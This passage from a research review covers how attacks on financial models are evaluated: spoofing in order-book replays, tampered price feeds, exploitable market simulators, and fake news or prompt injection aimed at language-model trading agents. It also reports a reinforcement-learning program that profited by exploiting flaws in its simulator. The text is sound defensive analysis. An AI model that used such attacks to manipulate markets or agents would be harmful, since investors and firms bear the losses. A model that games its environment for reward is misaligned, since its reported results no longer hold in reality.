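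The same approach would work for payments, using a bank's own daily curve and its busiest shops, but refused payments need separate treatment because many are submitted again. Visa allows shops to resubmit most kinds of refused payment up to 15 times in 30 days. A defence that raises more false alarms can therefore add to its own load, and a test with a fixed list of payments would leave out this extra load.

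## Tests of trading models on market replays and in simulated markets

Every order changes the order book, which is the next input to all the trading models, so a tester has to decide how the market will respond to each order in the test, including the attacker's.

### What one order does to the market

Most orders in the book are limit orders, which have a set price and stay in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at once at the best available price. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is €10.00, and there are offers to sell 300 shares at €10.02 and 500 at €10.03. A market order to buy 400 shares is filled with all 300 at €10.02 and another 100 at €10.03, so the buyer pays an average of €10.0225 per share. The best selling price is now €10.03. The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, which traders often treat as the current price, has risen from €10.01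 to €10.015.

A market replay adds the tested order to a recording of a real market and then continues with the recorded orders. For example, the tested order might buy 400 shares and raise the price. The people who sent the recorded orders never saw that purchase, and if the next recorded order was an offer to sell at €10.02, the price falls straight back. In a simulated market, programs generate the later orders from the current state of the order book, so the purchase can lead the simulated traders to raise their prices.

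Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, compared the two designs by their price impact, which is the average difference that an order makes to the later price:

$$I(l) = \mathbb{E}[P_{t+l} \mid \text{order}] - \mathbb{E}[P_{t+l} \mid \text{no order}]$$

Here $P_{t+l}$ is the midpoint a time $l$ after the order. Nobody can observe both terms in a real market, because a trader either places the order or doesn't, but a simulator can run both versions. Coletta and colleagues tested a program that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of all trading. In the replay, the price rose further than in the simulation and then quickly returned to its recorded path. In the simulation, about two thirds of the rise remained, which agrees with research on real markets. A large limit order to buy hardly moved the price in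 the replay but raised it in the simulation.

Spoofing depends on other traders reacting to waiting orders, but the traders in a replay can't react because their actions are already recorded. A replay can therefore test whether false orders change one model's forecast, but not whether they move the market.

### False orders in a recorded order book

Goldblum and colleagues tested forecasts in this way, using recordings of three Nasdaq shares from September and October 2019. For each share, they trained three models on 16 days of trading and tested them on the next four. The models were a linear model, a neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step.

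The attacker could add orders at the ten best prices on each side of the book. Each order stayed in the book until a recorded trade took place at its price, when the program counted it as filled. The attacker's orders could total at most $100,000. For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues also placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for two of the shares, where guessing would give 33.3%.

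| Share and model | No attack | Random orders | Attack | Average capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 | $26,808 |
| Ford, four-layer network | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2 | 37.5 | 29.0 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, four-layer network | 35.7 | 34.4 | 27.6 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | $5,327 |

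Random orders erased the four-layer Ford network's advantage over guessing, although Goldblum and colleagues conclude that such orders barely harm the models. The network was only 3.2 percentage points more accurate than guessing, and random orders lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. However, they required about 80 times as much capital as the adversarial attack.

The attack took accuracy far below guessing because the attacker already knew the right answer and kept adding orders until the forecast was wrong. The attacker also knew the model and could see the whole minute of trading before placing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues call these advantages unrealistic, so they ran a second test in which the attacker had to prepare one pattern of orders in advance and use it on later, unseen data. They counted how often the pattern turned a correct forecast into the one the attacker wanted.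 A pattern prepared on Ford's four-layer network succeeded on 36% of that network's forecasts, 12% of the linear model's and 40% of the LSTM's. The LSTM was the most vulnerable of the three in this test, but a tester who ran only the first test would have recommended it. It had seemed the hardest to attack there, probably because its gradients gave the attacker little guidance.

Nvidia's shares were much harder to attack than Ford's. One Nvidia share was worth about $180 at the time and one Ford share about $9, so each extra Nvidia share used more of the attacker's capital, and the attacker could make only coarse adjustments. A defence tested on one expensive share may therefore look good only because that share is hard to attack.

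The attacker lost less than a dollar per attack on average, before fees, because the shares an attacker ends up buying are about as likely to rise as to fall. A single attack could still lose much more. The replay gives the attacker perfect timing. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) doubt that the method would work on heavily traded shares, because the order book could change completely before the attacker's orders arrived.

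Goldblum and colleagues tested no defence. In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) found that changing how the data is arranged can act as a defence. The usual format lists the best prices that have orders, in sequence, with the number of shares at each. Suppose traders are offering to sell at €10.02, €10.04 and €10.05. A new order to sell one share at €10.03 moves €10.04 and €10.05 one place down the list, so every later column changes even though the market has hardly changed.

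Using a public dataset of five Helsinki shares, Wu and colleagues filled gaps between the prices in the order book with orders of the smallest permitted size. The accuracy of DeepLOB, a well-known forecasting network, fell from 77.3% to 51.4%. They then gave each possible price its own column, so that a small order changes only a few numbers slightly. Another network using a version of this format kept its accuracy of 78.8% under the same attack. Unusually for a defence, the new format also improved accuracy on ordinary data. But they had designed the attack to exploit the old format and did not test larger orders or an attack adapted to the new one, so the result shows only that they fixed one weakness.

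### One disturbance for a whole price feed

Nehemya and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the price data on its way to the trading firm. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, someone who has hacked the broker, or someone who intercepts the connection. This attacker needs much more access than one who places orders, but does not have to risk money in the market.

Three neural networks received 25 minutes of minute-by-minute share prices for large US companies and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. They were correct about two thirds of the time. The attacker prepared one pattern of price changes from 120 samples taken over three days, then added the same pattern to data from the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents on a share worth $141.

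With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, whatever the market was doing. Half of the test samples were real rises, so a model that almost always predicts a rise is right about half the time and is useless for trading. Random changes of the same size altered roughly one forecast in six, but in both directions, so the share of predicted rises moved by less than two percentage points. An evaluator needs both the number of altered forecasts and the share of predicted rises, because the first alone would make random noise look like a moderately successful attack.

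The pattern was weakest in the fifth week, when share prices fell sharply. Nehemya and colleagues had prepared it on data from calmer days. They also found that a pattern made for one network worked almost as well on the other two. But all three networks used the same code to prepare their data, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer to a firm with its own software.

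They tried two detectors and a form of adversarial training. One detector failed to find the altered data, and the other raised too many false alarms. Both had been trained on the 120 samples used to prepare the pattern, with the pattern added to 10% of them. With only 12 attacked examples to learn from, these detectors are not a fair test of what detectors can do.

In the adversarial training, 40% of the retraining data contained the attack pattern. Under attack, the share of cases in which the model predicted a rise fell from above 90% to around 70%, while its accuracy on ordinary data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since 50% is the neutral value for both measures, the defence removed about half of the attacker's influence and about half of the model's advantage over chance. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for trading. This conclusion may be too general,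 because they used a single fixed pattern, whereas standard adversarial training generates new attacks as the model changes.

A firm could buy the same prices from several brokers and discard any that disagree. This is the simplest of the suggested defences and seems the most promising. It would stop an attacker who controls only one feed, but the firm would have to pay for every feed and allow for small differences in timing.

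### From a wrong forecast to a lost profit

*The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) measured how attacks affected a trading system's final returns, which none of these tests did. It connected an LSTM, which forecast the next day's prices of 38 shares, to a complete trading system that bought and sold based on those forecasts. In a two-year replay without attacks, the system increased its starting capital by 25%.

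The attacker could add one small error to the price data for one share on one day, but had no access to the model and could not work out which day or error would do the most damage. The researchers repeated the replay with an error on each of the 666 days in turn. *SAMLAF*, Apruzzese and Rizvani's summary of the project, reports that the errors had almost no effect on the forecasts. However, more than 60% of them reduced the system's final return, although it still made a profit.

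A small error can have such a large effect because trading systems act on thresholds. Suppose a system buys a share if the model expects it to rise by at least 1%. The model forecasts 1.01%, but a false price lowers the forecast to 0.99%. This change of 0.02 percentage points would be too small to notice in an average of forecast errors. But the system doesn't buy the share, so it still has €10,000 that it can use to buy a different one the next day. The systems with and without the false price then hold different shares, and their returns may diverge for the rest of the two years.

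An attack can also cause a much larger forecast error without changing the trade. If it moves a forecast from 3% to 1.5%, for example, the system still buys the share. A firm that compared defences by forecast error alone would prefer one that prevented this attack to one that prevented a smaller error that changed the trade. To measure an attack's cost, a tester has to run the whole system, including its thresholds, cash limits and trading costs.

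The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the replays are not independent. If an error were equally likely to help or harm, about half of the replays would end with lower returns. With one replay per day, 60% is 400 of 666 replays, compared with about 333 expected by chance. That difference would be five standard deviations if the replays were independent, but they all use the same two years of prices and the same system, and errors on neighbouring days may push the system onto much the same path.

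Selection bias is also a reason to expect more than half of all errors to do harm. Researchers need a profitable system to attack, so they are likely to choose one that did well in the test period. Some of that success will have been luck, and almost any disturbance tends to replace a lucky sequence of trades with a more typical one. The attack was also close to a random disturbance, because the attacker could not aim it.

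The tester could settle much of this with a control, by making harmless changes, such as delaying one random order by a day, and counting how many of those replays ended with lower returns. If the figure were 57%, the attack would account for only about three percentage points. The summary includes neither this comparison nor the average loss. The average matters because fewer, larger gains could outweigh many small losses. The study is strong evidence that small errors can spread through a trading system, but much weaker evidence that attackers could profit from causing them.

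### How a backtest can mislead

A backtest runs a strategy on past data to estimate what it would have earned, and all the replays above share its weaknesses. The easiest to introduce by accident is hindsight, the use of information that was not available at the time of the trade. For example, a strategy might use a day's closing price to decide on a trade at that same price. A tester might also replay last year's market with this year's ten largest companies, which include the ones whose shares rose most. Hindsight can also favour the attacker, as it did in the first test by Goldblum and colleagues.

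Trading costs are often larger than the gains a model predicts. In the order book described earlier, a trader who buys at €10.02 and immediately sells at €10.00 loses 0.2%, before any fees. A model that correctly forecasts rises of 0.1% would lose money on every trade. Leaving out costs also distorts comparisons between defences. If an attack makes a system trade twice as often, much of the damage may come from costs, and a backtest without them would not count that damage.

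Market impact grows with the size of the order. In the example, an order for 300 shares costs €10.02 per share, but an order for 800 would take all the shares offered at both prices and cost an average of €10.026 per share. A replay with the full order book can include this immediate cost but not the reaction of traders who notice the purchase, so its results become less reliable as the tested orders become larger.

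Choosing the best of many runs is harder to detect, because each run may be correct. Suppose a tester tries 20 strategies that have no skill. Their yearly returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 15%. The expected return of the best one is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1,\dots,R_{20})\right] \approx 1.87 \times 15\% \approx 28\%$$

if the returns are independent and follow a normal distribution. A report on that strategy alone would describe an excellent year. The same thing happens when a researcher tries 20 versions of a defence on one replay and publishes the best. Testing the chosen version on a later period removes most of the error, provided that nobody goes back and chooses again. Coletta and colleagues add that even an honest backtest covers only one history, so a strategy can suit that history and fail in the next.

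### Markets made of trading programs

A simulator can produce as many market histories as the tester wants. It can be built from simple programs that trade with one another. Researchers often use ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which such programs send messages to a simulated exchange and receive messages from it.

The simplest programs are called zero-intelligence traders. In *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019), each one becomes active from time to time, cancels its old order and randomly chooses whether to buy or sell one unit. It sets a price slightly more favourable to itself than its own estimate of the share's value. A heuristic belief learner also uses recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, which helps it choose its price. *Get Real* (2019) adds market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time, and momentum traders,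 which buy when recent prices are above their longer average.

*Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) notes that Michael Wellman and Xintong Wang combined zero-intelligence traders and belief learners to study spoofing. The combination is useful because belief learners take information from other traders' orders, so false orders can deceive them. Zero-intelligence traders are unlikely to be misled this way because they largely ignore the order book.

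*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) gives results for a similar market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who compared the price with their own valuation, and ten fast traders who forecast prices from the order book. A spoofing program made money and caused the fast traders to lose money. Their losses grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. The experiment also tested the same program without the false orders. This is a better control than a market without the program, because it separates the harm caused by deception from the harm caused by adding a competitor.

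A trader can counter spoofing by relying less on the order book, but it then loses real information too. To measure this trade-off, a tester could run the market four times, with a trader that uses the book and one that ignores it, each with and without a spoofer. Suppose the first trader earns €100 without a spoofer and €40 with one, while the second earns €70 either way. Ignoring the book then earns more on average only if spoofers are present more than half the time. Spoofing might also do less harm if many traders relied less on the book, because it would become less profitable. A replay can't show this effect because the other traders in it never change their behaviour.

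Simulated markets made up of trading programs are better for learning how an attack works than for estimating losses. Real order data is anonymous, so researchers can't check whether the mix of programs resembles the mix of real traders. Coletta and colleagues consider such simulators too hard to match to real markets to evaluate a trading strategy realistically.

### When a strategy exploits the simulator

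Coletta and colleagues studied a simulator made of two neural networks trained on recorded orders. One generates the next order from a summary of the current market, and the other classifies orders as generated or real. Training continues until the generated orders are hard to tell from real ones. The first network can then produce a whole day of trading, one order at a time, and respond to orders from a strategy under test.

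Researchers usually check a market simulator by running it by itself and comparing its prices, volumes and bid-ask spreads with those of a real market. The simulator that Coletta and colleagues tested did well on this check, but a recording of a real market would pass it perfectly, even though a recording can't react to anything. They therefore also tested whether the simulator behaved realistically when an outside trader was trading in it.

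A very simple market-making program made steady profits, which would be implausible in a real market. Another strategy exploited one of the numbers in the market summary, the imbalance between waiting orders at the best prices:

$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{V_{\text{buy}}}{V_{\text{buy}} + V_{\text{sell}}}$$

With 100 shares on the buying side and 300 on the selling side, the imbalance is 0.25. If a trader offers to buy another 200, it rises to 0.5. A high imbalance often comes before a price rise in real markets, but the simulator had learned to rely on this pattern too much. The strategy kept a large buy order in the book, bought shares while the simulated price rose, and sold them at a profit.

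A third strategy exploited the simulator's practice of placing new orders at a set distance from the best price. One small order at a better price shifted all later orders on the same side of the market. When Coletta and colleagues let a reinforcement learning program search for profits on its own, it found a mixture of the first two strategies. It had learned to exploit the simulator, so there was no reason to expect the same profits elsewhere.

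They then trained three new versions of the simulator.

| Version | Strategy based on imbalance | Simple market making | Resemblance to real trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Profit | Profit | Good |
| More facts about the market | About break-even | Loss | As good or slightly better |
| Imbalance at the best prices removed | No longer controlled the price | Slight loss | Worse, with price moves above 20% in a day |
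| Imbalance measured at a random depth | Loss | Loss | Better than the previous version, with moves of around 10% |

The version that was hardest to exploit was less realistic than the second when run by itself. Testers needed to compare each version with recorded trading to catch implausible price trends, and to check separately for exploits, which that comparison would have missed. Every version still had the weakness in how the simulator places orders.

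Coletta and colleagues recommend testing a strategy in several simulators and perhaps judging it by the worst result. They also suggest that a simulator should err towards making profits too hard to earn. It is less clear which error is safer when testing a defence. The original simulator reacted more strongly to waiting orders than to actual purchases, the opposite of what they expected. Spoofing would probably do more damage in such a simulator than in a real market, so a defence against it would look more valuable than it is. A trading firm could check for this by running its existing programs in the simulator and comparing their simulated profits with their real ones.

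### Language models that trade on the news

Some newer trading systems use language models to interpret news, which gives attackers another way to attack them. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested a system that combined an LSTM's price forecasts with a language model's assessment of headlines. It traded ten large US shares from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. The replay included trading costs and carried out each end-of-day decision when the market next opened. Without attacks, the system gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version without news.

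The attacker could alter the headlines about one company on one day without any visible change. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the system no longer connected the story with the company. The other hid negative words in the headline that only the software would process. The researchers repeated the replay for every company on each day it had news. The first attack lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average and the second by 3.18. The most damaging case lowered the return by 17.7 points, but one attack raised it by 4.6.

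These averages are surprisingly large. News added 11.3 points to the return over the whole period, or about 0.003 points for each of as many as 4,200 combinations of company and day if shared evenly. Yet hiding one company's headlines for one day removed more than a thousand times that amount. As with the earlier price errors, the undisturbed system had probably made an unusually profitable series of trades, and nearly any disturbance led to a more ordinary result. The worst case supports this explanation, because both attacks caused exactly the same loss, on the same company and the same day early in the replay, although one hid the news and the other made it look bad. A control with harmless changes to headlines would again show how much of the loss is due to deception.

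The researchers also compared ten language models. Under the first attack, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, recognised the company in 88% of headlines, while FinBERT, the finance model used in the main test, recognised it in 0.9%. With o3, the final return changed by only 0.5 points on average. But without an attack, o3 earned 16.8%, 2.4 points less than FinBERT. On those figures, o3 would be the better choice only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months exceeded about 76%. A difference of 2.4 points in a single market history is too small to rank the models reliably, since one altered headline could change the result by more than that.

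A small program that converted the foreign letters back stopped the first attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Rizvani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch to other lookalike characters. Still, cleaning the text protects the profits of the better-performing model, whereas replacing it with a more robust model does not.

Attackers can also feed a trading model invented news, which doesn't require hidden characters. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed one October of trading in about 100 US shares. A language-model agent that chose its own tools gained 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with invented news added. Chance could explain the 6.3-point gap between the last two returns, because Yan and colleagues report only one result for each condition. The agent with real news at one point had 80% of its money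 in a single share, and its annual volatility of 30% corresponds to about 9% a month, which is larger than the gap. The tests also left out fees and the difference between expected and actual prices, which would have reduced the returns of whichever agent traded more.

Another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, gained 5.8% with the invented news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal performance. It had invested only 27% of its money on average, compared with 69% for the first agent under the same attack, so less of its money was at risk. Yan and colleagues suggest that its fixed structure limited the damage and that it had not recognised the false stories.

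Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested many more decisions, around 10,000 on 15 US shares. Their attacker could only post text where the agent collects news. Ordinary prompt injection, which tries to override the agent's instructions, changed 14% of decisions. Invented news changed 62%, and two short news stories changed the decision on all 15 shares. A story that had always changed the agent's decision never did so after Wang and Saxena removed a named source or an urgent label, although the claim was the same. The agent seems to have responded to the style of breaking news without checking whether the event had happened.

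Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful if it changes the action or the number of shares, so buying 90 shares instead of 100 counts as much as selling everything. They also ran the attacks with slightly more randomness than the decisions used for comparison, though this probably didn't inflate the results much, because some attacks changed nothing. A larger problem is that a changed decision isn't necessarily a bad one. If a company's chief executive really had been arrested, selling the shares might be sensible, and an agent that ignored all news would get a perfect score. Wang and Saxena recognise this problem and recommend reporting a defence's success together with how often it wrongly rejects real news.

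Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model, GPT-4o, resisted some types of attack completely, but invented facts still succeeded 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Having several agents debate the news left the success rate at 74%, while having separate agents report to a single decision-making agent reduced it to 9%. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) also found that well-chosen arrangements and instructions reduced the damage from false social media posts, but Wang and Saxena cite another study that concluded no arrangement is robust in itself. These conflicting results suggest a firm should test its own arrangement instead of relying on its general type.

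A test that labels its false news as hostile, even by accident, can make a vulnerable model look completely safe. One model ignored every false story when the text carried an explicit sign that it was hostile. When Wang and Saxena mixed the same stories into a real news feed, 46% of the attacks succeeded.

### Live benchmarks

Replays have an additional problem when the trader is a language model. Its training data may include what happened to a company after the date of the replay, and the model could use this to make profitable trades. In a test with false news, the training data might also show that the reported event never took place, which would make the model look more resistant than it would be to false news in live trading. *StockBench* (2025) therefore makes data from outside the model's training data one of its three requirements for a good benchmark, along with realistic interaction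 with the market and decisions over a long period.

Live benchmarks avoid the problem because nobody knows the next day's prices. *AI-Trader* (2025) runs six language models on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and the models have to find and check their own information. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that language models that did well on general tests did not necessarily trade well. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a benchmark that had been running for two months with daily trades, and criticises an earlier one for lasting only 24 days.

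These benchmarks measure how well agents trade when no one is attacking them. A tester could add an attack by running two identical agents at the same time and inserting false stories into the private news feed of only one. Even two months would be short for such a comparison. If the difference between the two agents' daily returns had a standard deviation of one percentage point, chance alone would typically separate them by about 6.5 points after 42 trading days. That is roughly the gap Yan and colleagues found between real and invented news.

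## Evidence from live systems

Most of the tests so far used recorded or simulated data. Banks and trading firms can also test a defended model in live use, usually in stages that each give the model more control over real decisions.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new model scores live payments, but the old model still makes every decision. The test exposes faults that a replay can miss, such as a field that arrives too late to use or a count that the live system updates only once an hour. It also shows how many alerts the new model would raise.

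Suppose a bank runs a new model in shadow for a month, during which a million payments arrive.

| Decision | Payments | Does the bank learn the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models accept | 997,000 | Usually, if customers report frauds |
| Only the new model would refuse | 1,000 | Usually, because the payments go through |
| Only the old model refuses | 500 | Rarely |
| Both models refuse | 1,500 | Rarely |

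If 300 of the 1,000 payments in the second row turn out to be fraudulent, the new model would have stopped 300 frauds that the old model let through, but also refused 700 genuine payments that the old model approved. The bank still doesn't know how many of the 500 payments that only the old model refused were fraudulent. If 400 were, the new model would have let through 100 more frauds overall than the old one.

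Shadow running can't show how fraudsters would react to the new model, because its scores block no payments and so give them no reason to change tactics. The results also tend to favour the new model. Fraudsters have had months to find payments that the old model accepts, and the frauds that get past it come partly from that search. Almost any sufficiently different model will catch some of them, with or without a defence against attacks. Once the new model goes live, fraudsters will start looking for its weaknesses. A bank could estimate the advantage that comes just from being different by running an ordinary retrained model in shadow alongside the defended one.

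Trading firms call the same procedure paper trading. The model reads live prices, and the firm records the orders the model would have sent. Paper trading cannot accidentally use information from the future, as a replay can, but other traders still cannot respond to the model's orders.

### Limited release and champion-challenger tests

In a limited release, the new model makes real decisions for a small share of customers, and the bank can quickly return those customers to the old model. The bank can now observe complaints, repeated attempts and changes in method.

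A small release of a new fraud model should assign whole cards to the model, not single payments. If the new model screens a random 1% of payments, a thief whose payment is refused can try again, and the old model will screen the retry 99 times out of 100. Assigning whole cards prevents this, but a small release still reveals little about determined attackers. A gang with 100 stolen cards would have about one under the new model, so the gang would have little reason to learn how to beat it.

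A champion-challenger test is a limited release set up as an experiment. The current model is the champion, one or more challengers each decide for a random group of cards, and the bank promotes a challenger that does better. Because frauds are rare, the test can take a long time. Suppose a challenger's cards make 100,000 payments a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. The champion would miss 60 of these frauds and the challenger misses 50. A count of about 60 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8, so a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. After four months the expected difference is 40 and the standard deviation is about 15, so the evidence is much stronger, but the thieves may have changed their methods several times by then.

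The comparison can also be wrong when the counts are large. Suppose a bank splits its cards into two equal groups, each of which would lose €100,000 a month under the champion. When the challenger refuses their payments, thieves put more effort into cards in the other group, which moves €20,000 of fraud there. The bank then loses €80,000 under the challenger and €120,000 under the champion. The challenger seems to have cut losses by a third, but the total is still €200,000. The bank can detect this by comparing total losses before and after it enlarges the challenger's group, though that comparison is less reliable because losses also change over time for other reasons.

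### Releasing some flagged payments on purpose

None of these tests shows whether the payments that the bank refused were fraudulent. One remedy is to let a small random share of such payments through and see which ones customers report as fraud. Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, described this method in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*.

The bank can release different shares of different payments, as long as it records the probability each time. It then estimates the total number of frauds among the flagged payments with a formula that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

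$$\widehat{F} = \sum_{i \in \text{released}} \frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if released payment $i$ turns out to be fraudulent and 0 if genuine, and $p_i$ is the bank's probability of releasing it. A payment released with a probability of 5% counts as 20 payments, because it represents itself and about 19 similar ones that the bank refused.

Suppose a model flags 10,000 payments in a week, and the bank releases 5% of those with moderately high scores and 1% of those with very high scores.

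| Fraud score | Flagged | Released | Frauds among the released | Weight | Estimated frauds among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 8,000 | 400 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Above 0.8 | 2,000 | 20 | 14 | 100 | 1,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 420 | 74 | | 2,600 |

Of the 420 released payments, 74 (18%) were fraudulent. The weighted estimate for all flagged payments is 26%. The unweighted figure is too low because the bank released relatively few of the riskiest payments. A similar correction did not help in the replay by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, where investigators' choices followed the fraud score. Here, a random draw decides which payments are released, using probabilities the bank set itself.

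The bank can use the same 420 payments to evaluate a defended model it has never deployed. Suppose that model would accept 202 of them, including 10 frauds from the lower band and one from the upper. It would then let through an estimated 10 × 20 + 1 × 100 = 300 of the frauds that the current model stops, and accept an estimated 3,900 more genuine payments. The standard error of the 300 is nearly 120, mostly because of the single fraud that counts as 100. Releasing more payments with very high scores would make the estimate more precise, but the bank would have to pay for more frauds.

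At €100 each, the 74 released frauds cost the bank €7,400. The bank could save money by never releasing payments above €500, but the sample would then contain no information about those payments, and weighting could not make up for the gap. The labels also depend on customers noticing small thefts, so the bank may need to phone some of the cardholders.

Releasing a random sample of flagged payments supplies the missing labels, but it doesn't show how thieves would react to a new model or to a refusal. The estimate covers only payments that thieves sent while the current model was in use, and a thief whose flagged payment is released doesn't make the second attempt that a refusal would have provoked.

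### A field experiment that paid people to cheat

Testing how people respond to a scoring rule requires giving them a reason to beat it. In an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) paid people to game both ordinary scoring rules and rules built to resist gaming, then compared the results.

Björkegren and colleagues modelled their experiment on digital credit apps, which decide how much to lend by analysing how a person uses their phone. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. The researchers cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to an app's estimate of a personal characteristic, such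 as income or intelligence.

The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. During the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change. Each week, some participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. The others received a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

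Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. A participant's best response is then

$$x^{*} = x + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

where $x$ is how often the person would normally do something, $\beta$ is the reward for doing it once more, and $c$ measures how hard it is to change. The measured cost was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of one cent would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. People also differed considerably. Those at the 90th percentile of ability changed their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th.

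The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful inputs. It assumes that behaviour will stay the same. The robust rule instead minimises the expected error after people have responded:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\left(x_k + \frac{\beta_k}{c_k}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the payment the person should receive, $\alpha$ is a fixed amount, and the cost $c_k$ varies from person to person. Accuracy falls when people respond differently, because a high score may then reflect either a high income or skill at gaming the rule. If everyone responded equally, the rule could subtract the same amount from every payment without losing accuracy. The robust rule gives less weight to behaviours where responses are likely to differ widely.

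The table shows the two rules for income, with weights in US cents. The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that participants could understand it.

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Weight in ordinary rule | Weight in robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
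| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

In the final weeks, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they earned a high income. The researchers randomly chose the characteristic, the rule and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it received the weights and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. Participants had to opt in each week before they saw their offer, so an unattractive offer could not put them off taking part.

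The next table gives the error in dollars, as the root mean square difference between the payment a person received and the payment they should have received. The last two columns combine eight characteristics.

| Conditions | Income, ordinary rule | Income, robust rule | All eight, ordinary | All eight, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to cheat | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Researchers' forecast, rule disclosed | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
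| Actual result, rule hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual result, rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rules' error across all eight characteristics was 51 cents lower than the ordinary rules' error. This 11% reduction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The paper's conclusion gives the advantage as 12%, which matches 51 cents divided by the robust rules' error rather than the ordinary rules' error. For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

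Keeping the rules secret protected them about as well as secrecy protected the models in the competition that Zaytsev and colleagues ran. When participants knew only the target, the ordinary rules' error was just 12 cents higher than with no incentive, and most of the estimated changes in participants' behaviour went against the direction the rules rewarded. When participants could see the formula, they changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction about three quarters of the time.

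Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rules, but that figure compares disclosed robust rules with hidden ordinary ones. Compared with hidden robust rules, the increase is 11%, which is still about half the increase for the ordinary rules.

The forecasts may be the most useful result for anyone who tests defences in a laboratory. The researchers had measured how real people responded to single incentives, which is far better evidence than most attack simulations have. They forecast an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, but they forecast $7.78 for the ordinary rules, and the actual figure was $4.64. The simulation therefore ranked the rules correctly but put the advantage of the defence at $3.76, more than seven times the 51 cents observed.

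Asking experts to estimate costs worked less well than measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and local staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to incentives. The correlation between predicted and measured costs was only 0.30. Measured costs varied by a factor of almost 100 across seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, but predicted costs varied by a factor of only 1.5. The attack budget that Melo and colleagues took from interviews with fraud experts might have similar errors, although those experts had seen many real frauds.

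The 11% is probably higher than randomly selected characteristics would have produced, because Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026, online appendix) favoured characteristics for which the two methods gave sufficiently different rules. One of the eight characteristics was the number of texts a participant had sent in the first week. An ordinary rule for that would naturally depend on texts, the easiest behaviour to change. The researchers also had to exclude one week because of a server failure and one characteristic because of a coding mistake. Some of the rules contained a small error in the estimated differences between people, but this was more likely to weaken the robust rules than to help them.

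Ten phone behaviours together explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so when nobody had a reason to cheat, paying everyone the same amount would have had an error at most about 1% higher than the ordinary rule's. A fixed payment also can't be gamed, but the main comparison leaves it out, so a reader can't tell whether the disclosed rules were better than no scoring at all.

### How far this is from organised fraud

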